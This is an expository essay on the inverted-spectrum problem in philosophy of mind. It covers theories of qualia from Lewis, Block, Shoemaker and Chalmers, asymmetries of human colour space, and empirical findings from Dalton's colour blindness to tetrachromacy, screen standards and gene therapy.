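Suppose that a tomato puts Invert in the brain state that grass produces in most people. Lewis held that in one good sense Invert sees green when looking at the tomato, because that state plays the role of seeing green in most people. But he thought that in an equally good sense Invert sees red, because the state plays the role of seeing red in Invert and a small group of similar people. To discover the difference, we would have to find out which brain states usually play which roles, and then examine Invert's brain.

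Oddly, the theory implies that what I feel can depend on other people. Schwitzgebel's title alludes to a madman whose pain might stop if everyone with the usual wiring were killed, since the people left would then determine what counts as normal. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, argues that Lewis's definitions depend so heavily on what is statistically normal in a population that they leave open whether anyone is experiencing red, green or blue.

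Lewis denied that his theory left out how pain feels. He ended *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, where he described these cases, by arguing that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. In a postscript published in 1983, he considered the objection that no amount of science can tell you what Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, tastes like if you have never tried it. He replied that tasting it gives you abilities, such as recognising the taste and imagining it later, but no new information. He refused to accept that two possibilities could be alike in every way known to science and yet differ in how things feel, because that "would be defeat". On his theory, therefore, two people cannot differ in qualia unless they differ in their brain states or in the usual roles of those states.

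### If tomatoes look red to both

Representationalists hold that an experience's quale depends on what the experience represents. In the simplest version of this view, anyone who truthfully says that tomatoes look red has told us which quale they have.

Critics use Invert to argue against this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

1. Neither Invert nor Nonvert misperceives the tomato's colour.
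2. The tomato is red and no other colour.
3. So it looks red to both.
4. But their qualia differ, and if representationalism were true, the tomato would have to look different in colour to each of them.
5. So representationalism is false.

The argument doesn't require Invert and Nonvert to function alike, so it can use a more modest example than Block and Fodor's. Critics give three reasons for the first premise. First, Invert finds ripe fruit as well as Nonvert does, so it would be arbitrary to say that only Invert has an illusion. Second, red things have reliably caused Invert's experiences of tomatoes since birth. Third, when Invert says "tomatoes look red to me", "red" has its ordinary meaning, so if the premise were false, Invert would constantly be wrong about how things look.

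In *Qualia: They're Not What They Seem*, Gibbons (2005) begins with similar reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He supposes that fire hydrants seem to Laverne the way grass seems to Shirley, although both have always called hydrants "red". They mean the same thing by the word, and each can know how things seem to her, so both are right when they say that hydrants seem red. Hydrants therefore seem the same to both of them, which contradicts the supposition. Gibbons concludes that inverted ways of seeming are impossible, even if the two women's brains differ.

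Block can accept that hydrants seem red to both people but reply that their qualia still differ, because a quale is not a way things seem. Gibbons answers that this removes the main reason for believing in inverted qualia. Most people who find the inverted spectrum plausible are imagining that things seem different to someone else. If they are wrong about that, they should not trust a nearly identical intuition about qualia.

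Some representationalists reject the first premise, and Michael Tye is willing to say that Invert is wrong about how tomatoes look. If so, Invert's testimony is misleading, and we could not learn about people's qualia simply by asking them. Others say that a tomato can be red for Nonvert and green for Invert, much as a tomato on a train can be moving relative to someone on the platform but stationary relative to a passenger. Shoemaker thought that tomatoes look red to both but that each person's experience also represents a property for which English has no word. According to *Shoemaker on Qualia, Phenomenal Properties and Spectrum Inversions* (2006), this account cannot describe an inverted spectrum. On any of these views, agreement that tomatoes are red would not show that people have the same quale.

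### Inverted Earth

Block thinks qualia are neither functional nor representational, and he thought Inverted Earth was a better argument for this than the inverted spectrum.

1. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and grass is red. The people there use our colour words the other way round, so they call the yellow sky "blue".
2. While you are asleep, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, change the colour of your skin and exchange you for your counterpart on Inverted Earth. The lenses cancel the inverted colours, so when you wake up and look at the yellow sky, it looks the way the sky always has.
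3. At first you are mistaken, because you believe that the sky is blue.
4. After fifty years, your word "blue" means yellow, as it does for everybody around you, and you correctly believe that the sky is yellow. Block compares this to mistaking Margaret Thatcher's double for Thatcher. If you lived among people who knew only the double, your thoughts would eventually be about her.
5. Nothing relevant has changed inside you, so the sky still gives you the same quale.

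When you left Earth, your experience of the sky represented blue. Fifty years later it represents yellow, but its quale is the same. If Block is right, the quale cannot be what the experience represents. The example also counts against long-arm functionalism, because yellow things now cause the experience and you use it to think about and deal with yellow things, yet it has the quale you used to get from blue things. A short-arm functionalist can accept all of this, since everything inside your skin works as before.

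Block's opponents therefore have to deny the fourth or fifth step. Some deny the fourth because they think evolution determines what an experience represents. Your ancestors' visual systems evolved to detect blue with this state, and fifty years on Inverted Earth would not change that. Block replies with the example of Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a human being, formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, so if his experiences represent anything, they must do so because of what causes them during his own life. What they represent could then change if he moved to Inverted Earth.

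Others deny the fifth step and say that your qualia slowly change along with what your experiences represent. You don't notice because the contents of your memories change too. Gibbons uses another example to make such unnoticed changes easier to believe. When you arrive on Inverted Earth, you mistake a stranger for an old friend. After enough years together you really are friends, though you never notice when this becomes true. But a friendship partly consists of a shared history, whereas most people expect the look of the sky to depend on what is happening in them now. If qualia do change in this way, brain scans taken before and after the fifty years could not reveal the change.

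The dispute is over three claims that cannot all be true: what an experience represents depends partly on a person's surroundings, an experience's quale is what it represents, and a person's qualia depend only on what is inside the person. Block rejects the second, while Tye and the American philosophers Fred Dretske and William Lycan reject the third. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, thinks much of the argument between Block, Tye and Lycan comes from confusion about who has to prove what, and that Inverted Earth is a bigger problem for theories based on reliable causes than even Block's side has recognised.

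Critics also doubt that any lenses could cancel the inverted colours perfectly, because human colour vision is so irregular. Block responds by imagining a race much like us for whom the lenses would work perfectly. The example then loses the advantage of being biologically possible, and it is unclear whether it is a better argument against functionalism than zombies are.

### A switch in the brain

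David Chalmers accepts that two functionally identical systems with experiences inverted relative to each other are conceivable, but argues that the laws of nature almost certainly rule them out. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which for a brain might mean describing each neuron. He holds that any two systems with the same organisation at this level of detail have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon chips.

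He argues for it by supposing the opposite, for instance that I experience red when I look at an apple while a silicon duplicate of me experiences blue.

1. Picture a series of brains between mine and the duplicate's, each with another tenth of its neurons replaced by chips that do the same job.
2. Red and blue are too different to be connected by ten steps that are each too small to notice. So at least two neighbouring brains in the series have qualia that one person could easily tell apart.
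3. These two brains differ only in one circuit, which is neural in one and silicon in the other. Put the silicon circuit into the first brain as a backup, with a switch between the two.
4. When someone flips the switch, the first brain becomes like the second, so its owner's quale changes, say from red to blue. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colours "dance".
5. But the two circuits do the same job, so the owner says and thinks just what they would have said and thought anyway.
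6. So a rational person who was paying full attention to the apple would fail to notice that its colour kept changing.

Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the original supposition. His argument also applies to Shoemaker's view that the kind of brain state determines the quale, because the switch changes the kind of state but not its role. The switch is a faster version of Ann's operation, after which she could detect no change even though her brain states were of a new kind.

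The conclusion is weaker than functionalism because, as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, it still allows functional duplicates to have different experiences in worlds with other laws of nature. Block and Fodor's argument against identifying qualia with functional states could therefore succeed even if people who function alike always see colours alike in the actual world.

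Chalmers also admits that his argument doesn't rule out very small inversions. Ten unnoticeable steps might lead from a dark red to a slightly darker one, so functional duplicates could perhaps have slightly shifted spectra. He thinks this unlikely, since it would be odd if small inversions were naturally possible but large ones were not. If colour experience depends on a small area of the brain, the surgeon could replace that whole area at once, and the argument would then apply to any noticeable difference.

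Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, object that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. To notice a change, the man with the silicon circuit would have to compare the apple's present look with how it looked a moment ago. But remembering a colour probably uses some of the same brain areas as seeing it. If the silicon circuit makes him see the apple as blue, it also makes him remember it as blue, so he notices no change. They add that we would not expect him to notice anything if the surgeon had replaced his whole brain, because he would be in the same state as if he had always had the silicon brain.

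Chalmers thought that if someone actually performed the experiment, the person would report no change, and the evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". But the person would give that report whether or not the quale changed:

Pr(reports no change | the quale changed) = Pr(reports no change | the quale stayed the same) = 1.

The report favours neither hypothesis on Sober's account of evidence. The argument depends instead on the principle that attentive, rational people notice large changes in their experience. Chalmers defends this principle by pointing out that the molecules in our brains change constantly. If a quale could change without any change in function, our own colour experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing. This is a serious objection, but someone can think that a quale depends on having neurons without thinking that it depends on every molecule in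 them. And in the everyday cases that support the principle, such as a light changing from red to green, brain function changes along with the experience, so these cases cannot show what would happen if the experience changed alone.

| Position | Could functional duplicates have different qualia? | What would reveal a difference between two people? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, as Harman and Dennett defend it | No | Behaviour, or tracing the causes and effects of their inner states |
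| Shoemaker's compromise | Yes | Finding different kinds of brain state in the same role, or fusing the two people |
| Lewis's theory | Yes, in one sense | Finding that one person's brain state plays another role in most people |
| Representationalism, in its simplest version | Only if tomatoes look different in colour to them | What they say about how things look, unless one of them is mistaken about it |
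| Block's view | Yes | Perhaps a difference in their brains, but nothing they say or do |
| Chalmers's principle | Not under the actual laws of nature, except perhaps very slightly | A difference in the detailed organisation of their brains |

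## Would a swap of colours show up in behaviour?

Locke assumed that a man who saw violets as others see marigolds, and marigolds as others see violets, would talk and choose like everyone else. The philosopher Bernard Harrison questioned this in 1967, and C. L. Hardin and Austen Clark, among others, later made the same objection. They argued that the colours people see form such an asymmetrical pattern that swapping them would change what a person says and how they sort things.

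A little notation makes the objection exact. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be how different the colours *a* and *b* look to Nonvert, and let *f*(*a*) be the colour whose quale Invert gets from things of colour *a*. Invert will judge similarities as Nonvert does only if, for every pair of colours,

*d*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*).

Mathematicians call a rearrangement a symmetry if it leaves every distance unchanged. You can rearrange the corners of a square in several ways without changing the distances between them, but any rearrangement of the corners of a triangle with three unequal sides changes at least one distance. The objection is that human colours are more like the triangle.

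The half turn of the hue circle seemed to pass this test because the Natural Color System puts a quarter turn between neighbouring unique hues, however many shades people can tell apart in each quarter. The American painter Albert Munsell designed a system in which equal steps are supposed to look equally large, and its colour solid is less regular.

### Yellow is light and blue is dark

Munsell's lightness scale runs from 0 for black to 10 for white. On printed Munsell charts the most saturated yellows are at about 8 and the most saturated blues at about 4 or 5. A half turn of the hue circle swaps yellow and blue, so anyone proposing such a swap has to explain what happens to this difference in lightness.

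Suppose the swap does not change lightness. A lemon, whose lightness is about 8, must then give Invert the quale of a blue as light and vivid as the lemon's yellow. Nonvert never has such a quale, because all blues that light are pale. If the lemon gives Invert a pale blue quale instead, she will group lemons with pastels.

Suppose instead that the swap preserves vividness. The lemon gives Invert the quale of the strongest blue, and a cornflower gives her that of the strongest yellow. If asked which is lighter, she will say the cornflower, and her answer will reveal the swap.

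Locke's example fails in the same way. A marigold is much lighter than a violet, so a boy whose two sensations were swapped would see the violet as lighter. He could still fetch the right flower when asked, but Locke overlooked that people also compare one sensation with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Locke was wrong to think his case possible, assuming that it involved a rotation of the hue circle and that the boy was otherwise an ordinary human being.

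No single relation between sensations fits everything the boy is taught about the word "lighter", unless black and white have changed places for him too. Adults tell him that marigolds are lighter than violets, and perhaps he attaches the word to whatever relation he finds between those two sensations. But he also hears that snow is lighter than coal, and his sensations of snow and coal are the ordinary ones, so the same relation doesn't hold between them.

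### Palmer's three reversals

In 1999 Stephen Palmer described three swaps that avoid the problem of the light yellows. He treated colour space as having three axes (red–green, blue–yellow and black–white) and asked which of them could be reversed together. The table compares his swaps with the half turn.

| Swap | Quale Invert gets from a tomato | From a lemon | From snow | Purples trade places with |
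|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half turn of the hues | bluish green | blue | white | yellowish greens |
| Red–green reversed | yellowish green | yellow | white | bluish greens |
| Blue–yellow and black–white reversed | bluish red | dark blue | black | oranges |
| All three axes reversed | bluish green | dark blue | black | yellowish greens |

Swapping only red and green does not change how lemons and cornflowers look. If blue and yellow are swapped along with black and white, lemons give Invert a dark quale, but so does snow, and she has learned to call dark qualia "light". She therefore agrees that lemons are lighter than cornflowers.

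The last column shows a further difficulty. Munsell divided the hue circle into 100 steps and spaced five principal hues evenly around it: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. From yellow to green is 20 steps, and so is red to yellow or green to blue. From blue to red is 40 steps, because purple lies between them. (Munsell's principal hues match the unique hues only roughly, so these counts are approximate.)

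Under the half turn, purple things give Invert the qualia that Nonvert gets from yellowish greens. Forty steps of purple are squeezed into 20 steps of qualia, so two purples one step apart look only half a step apart to Invert, and she will fail to distinguish some pairs that Nonvert can tell apart. Neighbouring yellowish greens would look about twice as different to her as they do to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem with purples as an objection to the half turn and to reversing red and green. It also applies to Palmer's other two reversals, because each of them swaps the long quarter of the circle with a short one.

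### Brown, pink, warm and cool

Some irregularities appear when a colour gets darker or paler. Dark blue is still blue, but dark yellow is brown, which most people see as a different colour from yellow. Suppose Invert has blue–yellow and black–white reversed. Navy things give her a light yellow quale, and pale blue things give her a brown one. Everyone around her treats navy and pale blue as shades of one colour, but to her they should look like two different colours.

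Pink is a similar case. Pale bluish red, which we call pink, looks quite unlike strong bluish red, whereas pale greenish yellow looks much like strong greenish yellow. If Invert's experiences of these two families were swapped, she would wonder why English has a special word for pale bluish red but none for pale greenish yellow, when her own experience suggests the reverse.

These examples are weaker evidence than the lightness of yellow, because people learn their colour categories from each other. Invert might see navy and pale blue as belonging together only because she has always heard one name for both. To find out whether brown looks different from yellow regardless of language, researchers would have to ask people how similar colours look and ignore what they call them.

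The same doubt applies to warmth. If people learn from fires and cold water to call red warm and blue cool, Invert will learn this too, and she will call tomatoes warm whatever quale they give her. Hardin suggested that the difference may not come from learned associations with temperature. If he is right, someone with red and green reversed might find strawberries oddly cool. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a commentary on Palmer, argues more broadly that the nature of a colour experience depends on its relations to things outside colour space as well as to other colours.

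Thresholds can measure irregularities without relying on colour names. Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Importance of hue*, report that, in a colour space built from comparisons of cone signals, people need a larger change to notice a difference in saturation than in hue. The gap is widest among the oranges and smaller among the purples. If people notice small differences between qualia, a swap that moved orange elsewhere would change where in the colour space a person was best at telling colours apart.

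### Why four hues look unmixed

All the swaps in the table send unique hues to unique hues, as any swap must to stay hidden. But it has long been unclear why four hues should look unmixed. Early in the visual system, cells compare cone signals along two axes. One contrasts long-wavelength (L) with medium-wavelength (M) cones, and the other contrasts short-wavelength (S) cones with both. Neither axis runs neatly from unique red to unique green or from unique blue to unique yellow.

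Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, trace the four hues to the colours of the natural world. They gathered 503 images from five collections, of scenes in Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia. They left out images containing man-made objects, because people choose the colours of these and might build their own biases into them. Then they calculated how the three types of cone would respond to each of more than 225 million pixels.

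Most pixels were close to grey. Strong colours were rare, but much more common than in a bell curve with the same spread. Excess kurtosis, which measures this surplus of extreme values and is 0 for a bell curve, was −0.6 for lightness, 4.3 for the contrast between S cones and the others, and 27.0 for the contrast between L and M cones. There were also more extreme values towards red than in the opposite direction.

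The researchers then had a program rebuild each colour from a small set of basic colours, using as little of them as possible. For a pixel's colour **x**, the program chose an amount *s*ᵢ of each basic colour **a**ᵢ, never less than zero, to minimise

½‖**x** − Σ *s*ᵢ**a**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *s*ᵢ.

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt colour, the second measures the total amount used, and λ sets the balance between them. This method is called sparse coding. The program also adjusted the basic colours to make the weighted sum of the two parts, averaged over all the pixels, as low as it could.

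With six basic colours, the program produced red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. With eight, it added brown and violet. With four, it produced red, a yellowish green, and bluish versions of black and white. The six-colour version never used red and green together, or blue and yellow, although it was not programmed to keep them apart. Olshausen, quoted in Optics & Photonics News' *Why Do Humans See Color in Four Hues?* (2026), compares this to a compass, where someone going north is not going south.

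When the researchers rotated the hues of the six-colour set, it scored worse, so the set works best in one orientation. Red and green are not exact opposites in the space of cone signals, because a straight line between them misses grey. The program used red and blue for a wider range of hues than it used green and yellow for, as people had done in an earlier experiment by De Valois and colleagues. Every swap in the table exchanges at least one wide-ranging hue with a narrower one. If Invert's judgements followed her qualia, she would find a trace of red, or of blue, in fewer things than Nonvert does.

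The theory therefore adds to the case that human colours have no hidden symmetry, and it gives a reason for this, which is that the scenes in which people evolved are asymmetrical too. How much it adds depends on whether it is true of people, and Nield (2026), in *Here's Why Everything You See Is a Mix of Red, Yellow, Green*, notes that tests with human participants are still to come. Belsten and colleagues treated each pixel separately, ignoring objects and edges, and they excluded another large image collection because its statistics differed substantially from those of the rest. They also mention a rival explanation by Philipona and O'Regan, in which the unique hues belong to surfaces whose effect on the cones changes unusually little with the lighting.

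Some vision scientists doubt that red, green, blue and yellow are special. Bosten and Boehm found in 2014 that people can describe colours in terms of teal, lime, orange and purple. Those four did worse than the usual four as basic colours for natural scenes, but that result is about efficient coding and doesn't settle how the hues look. If no hue really looks unmixed, inversion faces one fewer obstacle, because Invert has no pure red to misdescribe.

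A believer in inverted spectra can also accept the whole theory. It explains why the human brain might sort cone signals into six kinds, and Invert and Nonvert could both sort them this way. It doesn't explain why the kind of signal that tomatoes produce should come with one quale rather than another. The asymmetries count against a case like Invert's only if the similarities between qualia are the same for everyone who has them, so that anyone who had Nonvert's yellow and Nonvert's blue would find the yellow lighter. That is very plausible, but it is an assumption about qualia that photographs can't establish.

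### Creatures with simpler colours

Sydney Shoemaker thought that little in this debate depended on the peculiarities of human colour. He pointed out that we know from photographs and films what it would be like to see only black, white and grey. In a creature that saw nothing else, black could trade places with white, and each dark grey with the matching light grey. The vision scientist Knut Nordby actually had such vision and wrote an account of it.

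Even with greys, people respond differently to lighter and darker shades. Shi and Eskew (2026), in *Analysis of natural images reveals response polarity differences in the cones*, summarise experiments in which people judged patches lighter or darker than their background. The change people perceived levelled off as patches got lighter, but followed a differently shaped curve as they got darker. People also noticed smaller changes in patches that were already darker than the background than in patches that were already lighter. Someone with black and white exchanged would instead notice smaller changes in the lighter patches. This also affects two of Palmer's reversals, which exchange black with white.

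However, Shoemaker's argument needs only a possible creature whose greys are evenly spaced, and Ned Block argues similarly about colour in general. Even if human genes make people readier to name light red than light green, there could be people who found both equally natural to name, and perhaps genetic engineers could produce some. Block thinks this possibility is enough to refute functionalism, because functionalism is a theory about minds of every kind. The creatures with the inverted spectrum in the Block–Fodor argument therefore don't need to be human.

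The new theory of the unique hues lends some unexpected support to Block's claim that creatures with a symmetrical colour space are possible. If human colour space is asymmetrical because colours are unevenly distributed in scenes on Earth, then creatures that evolved among more evenly distributed colours might have a symmetrical one. But the possibility of such creatures does little to show whether another human being sees red as you do, and the irregularities of human colour can still count as evidence on that question.

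David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon would also reject the creatures. In a 2000 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". If they are right, Shoemaker's greys and Block's altered humans are both impossible.

This claim is much stronger than the one about human colours, and no measurement of human vision could prove it. If a creature saw only two shades, swapping them would preserve every distance, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. To rule out such a creature, Hilbert and Kalderon must either deny that two shades make a quality space or count something besides distance, such as a connection between one of the shades and brightness or alarm. But one could reply that Invert could have learned such connections, as she might have learned that red is warm.

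Even for human beings, the asymmetries show at most that Invert cannot have Nonvert's own qualia in a different order. She might instead have qualia that he never has, arranged in the same asymmetrical pattern. Schlick's suggestion that green paper might give someone an experience like a musical tone is an extreme version of this possibility. Her experiences could all differ from his but keep the same relations to one another, just as a tune played in another key keeps its intervals although every note is different. Palmer held that behaviour reveals only these relations.

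Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that this is impossible because nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have all the same relations. The comparison with music does not rebut this argument, since we can identify each note by its frequency but have no independent way to identify a quale. People who find inversion intelligible will reply that they can specify one set by having those experiences, and the other as a set unlike it. Verificationists and their critics disagree about whether the two sets can be specified this way.

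### Detectable but not detected

Even if every colour swap would make some difference to behaviour, we might not know whether any swaps have occurred. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a red–green inversion might be behaviourally detectable but still go unnoticed because the difference could be extremely subtle.

Swaps vary a good deal in this respect. If other people had my colours turned halfway round the circle, with vividness preserved, they would say that cornflowers are lighter than lemons. Almost nobody does. On Sober's account of evidence, ordinary conversation therefore favours "others have my yellow" over this particular rival, since

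Pr(they call lemons lighter | others have my yellow) > Pr(they call lemons lighter | others have the half turn).

Byrne's sceptical argument starts from the premise that nothing people say or do favours one hypothesis over the other. That premise is false for the half turn if qualia keep their similarities to one another when they are swapped.

We can learn much less from conversation about a reversal of red and green alone. People seldom discuss how many purples they can distinguish, and if someone confused neighbouring purples, an eye clinic would probably diagnose slightly poor colour discrimination. The examiner would have no reason to suspect an inversion, because differences in the lens or the cones could produce the same errors. To recognise an inverted person, researchers would have to know the whole pattern of errors that a given swap produces and find someone who made all of them.

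Vision scientists have nevertheless taken the red–green case seriously. In 1974 Piantanida used the genetics of certain colour deficiencies to suggest that a few people might really have red and green swapped. According to the same notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this now seems unlikely.

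## Which differences in colour experience have been found, and how?

About 8% of men of European descent confuse some reds with greens, yet hardly anyone had written about this before 1794, when the English chemist John Dalton described his own colour vision to a learned society in Manchester. The difference went almost unnoticed because colour-blind people learn colour words from everyone else and usually apply them to the right things. Dalton discovered it by making the right comparison, and researchers have since found other differences in the same way.

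### Dalton's geranium

Dalton had long thought that people gave several colours the wrong names. In 1792 he happened to look at a geranium by candlelight. Other people called the flower pink, but to Dalton it looked sky-blue by day and red by candlelight, with no blue in it. He asked his friends to look at it in both lights, and only his brother saw the same change. To Dalton, a laurel leaf was also a good match for a stick of red sealing wax.

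Dalton's colour experiences must have differed from most people's, by the same reasoning as Shoemaker's argument about Fred and Greta. The leaf and the wax gave Dalton roughly the same quale, but they give most people two very different ones. His quale cannot have matched both, so at least one of the objects gave him a quale that it does not give most people. This reasoning assumes that it makes sense to compare qualia between people, but not that we know what Dalton's were like. We can't tell from it whether the leaf, the wax or both looked different to him.

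Dalton guessed that the fluid inside his eyes was blue and absorbed red light. After he died in 1844, his doctor, Joseph Ransome, found that the fluid was clear. Ransome also cut a hole in the back of one eye, and reds and greens looked normal through it. In 1995 David Hunt and colleagues extracted DNA from the remains of the eyes and found that Dalton had lacked the gene for the pigment in M cones. Some people have all three pigments, but one responds best to an unusual wavelength. According to *Clinical Applications of the Cone Contrast Test in Ophthalmology and Neurology*, faults in the L or M pigment cause red–green deficiencies, and faults in the S pigment cause yellow–blue ones.

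### When two lights match

Two lights look the same to someone, in the same surroundings, if each type of cone in that person's eye responds equally to both. Let A(λ) and B(λ) be how much of each light there is at wavelength λ, and let c(λ) be how sensitive a type of cone is to that wavelength. The lights match if

Σ A(λ)c(λ) = Σ B(λ)c(λ)

for every type of cone the person has, where Σ means adding up over all wavelengths. Most people have three such equations to satisfy, and Dalton had two, so more pairs of lights matched for him. Lights with very different wavelengths can satisfy all three, which is how a screen that emits only red, green and blue light can show a convincing lemon.

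Clinics test for red–green deficiencies with an instrument called an anomaloscope. The patient sees an amber light and a mixture of red and green, and adjusts the mixture until the two look the same. S cones barely respond to these lights, so for most people the match depends only on L and M cones. They see a match when the mixture produces the same ratio of L to M responses as the amber light.

*Assessment of the Penn anomaloscope* calculates which mixtures people with unusual pigments should choose. Some people have a second, slightly different L pigment (L′) in place of the M pigment. For them, a mixture matches the amber when both lights produce the same ratio of L to L′ responses, so they choose a mixture that looks wrong to most people. Someone like Dalton has only one type of cone that responds to these lights, and can match the amber with any mixture, even pure red or pure green,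 by adjusting the brightness.

### Which green is pure green?

People with normal colour vision also disagree about colours. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 of them to find unique green, a green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish, among single-wavelength lights. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this range large because a light only 15 nanometres from a person's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Later studies have found ranges at least as wide.

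*Seeing through another's eyes*, by Simoncelli and Webster, reports that differences in people's lenses and cones do not predict how colours look to them. For example, some people have about as many L cones as M cones and others have ten times as many L cones, yet this ratio does not affect how colours look. The brain apparently compensates, much as it did for the people who wore red filters in Neitz and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has fully explained the remaining differences in how colours look to people.

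Simoncelli and Webster developed a procedure that adjusts images to allow for differences in how people perceive colours. Any such correction depends on the assumption that two people have the same experience when they judge a colour the same way, as does the comparison between Smith's greens and Jones's.

If we accept the assumption, shifted spectra can replace the imaginary Invert in the argument against representationalism, because the same patch gives Smith and Jones different qualia and nothing about their eyes suggests that either is misperceiving it. But shifted spectra cannot do so in the argument against functionalism, because Smith and Jones choose different patches and so are not functional duplicates.

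### The dress

In February 2015 millions of people argued online about the colours of a dress in a photograph. Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people, of whom 57% said they saw blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown. The dress itself was blue and black. People looking at the same screen disagreed, so differences between screens did not cause the disagreement.

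The usual explanation is that people's visual systems make different assumptions about the lighting. Suppose part of the photograph sends 50 units of red light, 55 of green and 70 of blue to the eye (these numbers are invented). If the visual system assumes that bluish light fell on the dress in the same proportions, it treats the cloth as reflecting all colours equally, and the cloth looks white. If it assumes a yellowish light of 100, 95 and 75 units, it treats the cloth as reflecting half the red light and more than nine-tenths of the blue, and the cloth looks blue.

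Pascal Wallisch surveyed more than 13,000 people and reported in 2017 that those who thought the dress was in shadow, where daylight is bluish, were more likely to see it as white and gold. This fits the explanation that people saw different colours because they assumed different lighting, though they may also have judged the lighting by the colours they saw.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. When Karl Gegenfurtner and colleagues had 15 people adjust a patch to match the dress, the settings differed mainly in lightness, and people who said "white" chose lighter ones. But some people who have seen the photograph change from one version to the other say that the dress itself looked different. Schlick could accept that comparison, because both experiences belong to one person. It gives no reason to think that white or blue looks different to different people, and someone with inverted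 colours could have taken either side.

### Women with four types of cone

The genes for the L and M pigments are on the X chromosome. A woman has two X chromosomes, and each of her cones uses only one of them. If one carries the usual genes and the other carries a gene for an altered pigment, she has four types of cone. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that about 12% of women have four types.

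Researchers looked for women who could use a fourth type of cone, partly with a version of the amber test. For most people, some mixture of red and green light looks exactly like amber. If a woman has three types of cone that respond to these lights, the mixture must affect all three as amber does, so there may be no match. Of 24 women known to carry one common alteration, only one behaved on every test as though she had four-dimensional colour vision. Her three pigments for longer wavelengths had well-separated peak sensitivities.

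A fourth pigment is of little use if it closely resembles one of the others. For example, the L pigment has two common versions, and Ragoo (2024) puts their peak sensitivities only 2 to 7 nanometres apart. For a woman with both versions, a colour match must satisfy a fourth equation, but lights that satisfy the usual three will nearly satisfy that one too.

The woman who passed every test can tell apart some lights that look the same to most of us, just as Dalton's friends could tell apart colours that looked the same to him. So at least one light in each such pair gives her a quale that it does not give us. We can infer this difference from her choices without learning what her experience is like.

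### Two projectors

In a more recent case, people at a meeting were comparing two cinema projectors. The colours looked the same to everyone except one person who worked in the industry, who thought they looked very different. According to RexMolón's *Por qué vemos colores distintos en la misma pantalla*, the display consultant John Frith took the case to University College London, where researchers found that this person had a red–green deficiency that nobody had noticed. One of the researchers, Andy Rider, had learned of his own deficiency only at about 35, when he joined the university's colour vision laboratory.

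Rider, Frith and Andrew Stockman later published a 2026 study of why some modern screens look different to different people, even those without colour blindness. Engineers set up a screen for a "standard observer", an average of many people's cone sensitivities. In a presentation on display standards, Stockman lists four ways in which individuals differ from this average: the density of the lens, the density of the yellow pigment over the centre of the retina, the density of the cone pigments, and the wavelengths those pigments absorb best.

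These differences matter more when a screen's red, green and blue lights each cover a narrow range of wavelengths. Suppose your L cones respond best to slightly longer wavelengths than mine. If a lamp emits a broad band, your cones may respond more than mine to some of the light and less to the rest, so the differences partly cancel. They cannot cancel if a laser emits only a single wavelength. But a screen needs narrow bands to show very vivid colours. The older Rec. 709 standard covers 35.9% of the visible colours on Stockman's diagram, and the newer Rec. 2020 standard covers 75.8%.

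According to *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics* (2026), differences between observers affect narrow-band devices more than broad-band ones, but individuals do not see exactly the specified colour on broad-band displays either. Emery and Webster (2019) describe growing interest in giving each viewer a personal colour profile. Such a profile could make one screen match a real lemon for you and another match it for me, but it would not show that the lemon looks the same to both of us.

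### One colour-blind eye

A few people are colour-blind in only one eye, so they can make the comparison that Dalton could not. In the 1950s Clarence Graham and Yun Hsia studied a woman whose left eye was red–green colour-blind and whose right eye was normal. They showed a light to her left eye and had her adjust a second light, shown to her right eye, until the two looked the same hue. A light of about 502 nanometres had no hue for her left eye. She matched all longer wavelengths with a yellow of about 570 nanometres and all shorter ones with a blue of about 470.

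Her matches agree with Dalton's own report that most of the spectrum looked either yellow or blue to him. They also suggest that the leaf and the wax both looked like shades of yellow to him. If so, both looked different to him than to other people.

We can conclude this only if a colour-blind eye gives people the same experiences whether or not their other eye is normal. The woman's brain had received normal signals from her right eye all her life, and may have learned from them how to treat the signals from her left, whereas Dalton's brain never had any signals from M cones. One-eyed colour blindness may also have a different cause from the usual inherited kind. Still, her case is better evidence about Dalton's experience than his words alone, because he might have learned to call two quite different qualia "yellow" and "blue". Researchers comparing similarity judgements have also failed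 to align the colours of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision.

### Cones that start working late

Gene therapy lets researchers compare an individual's vision before and after treatment. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues gave the gene for the missing pigment to adult squirrel monkeys that had been red–green colour-blind from birth. The monkeys became able to pick out coloured patches that they had previously confused with grey. They could not report whether they had gained a new kind of colour experience or only a new use for the kinds they already had.

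Human patients can describe how treatment has changed their vision. In 2023, Ayelet McKyton and colleagues reported on four people with achromatopsia, a condition in which the cones have never worked and people see only in shades of grey. Doctors had given one eye of each patient a working copy of the faulty gene. The patients saw no rainbow, and standard colour tests still found no colour vision, but all four said that red objects on dark backgrounds now looked different. In specially designed tests, they could detect a coloured target with the treated eye but not with the other.

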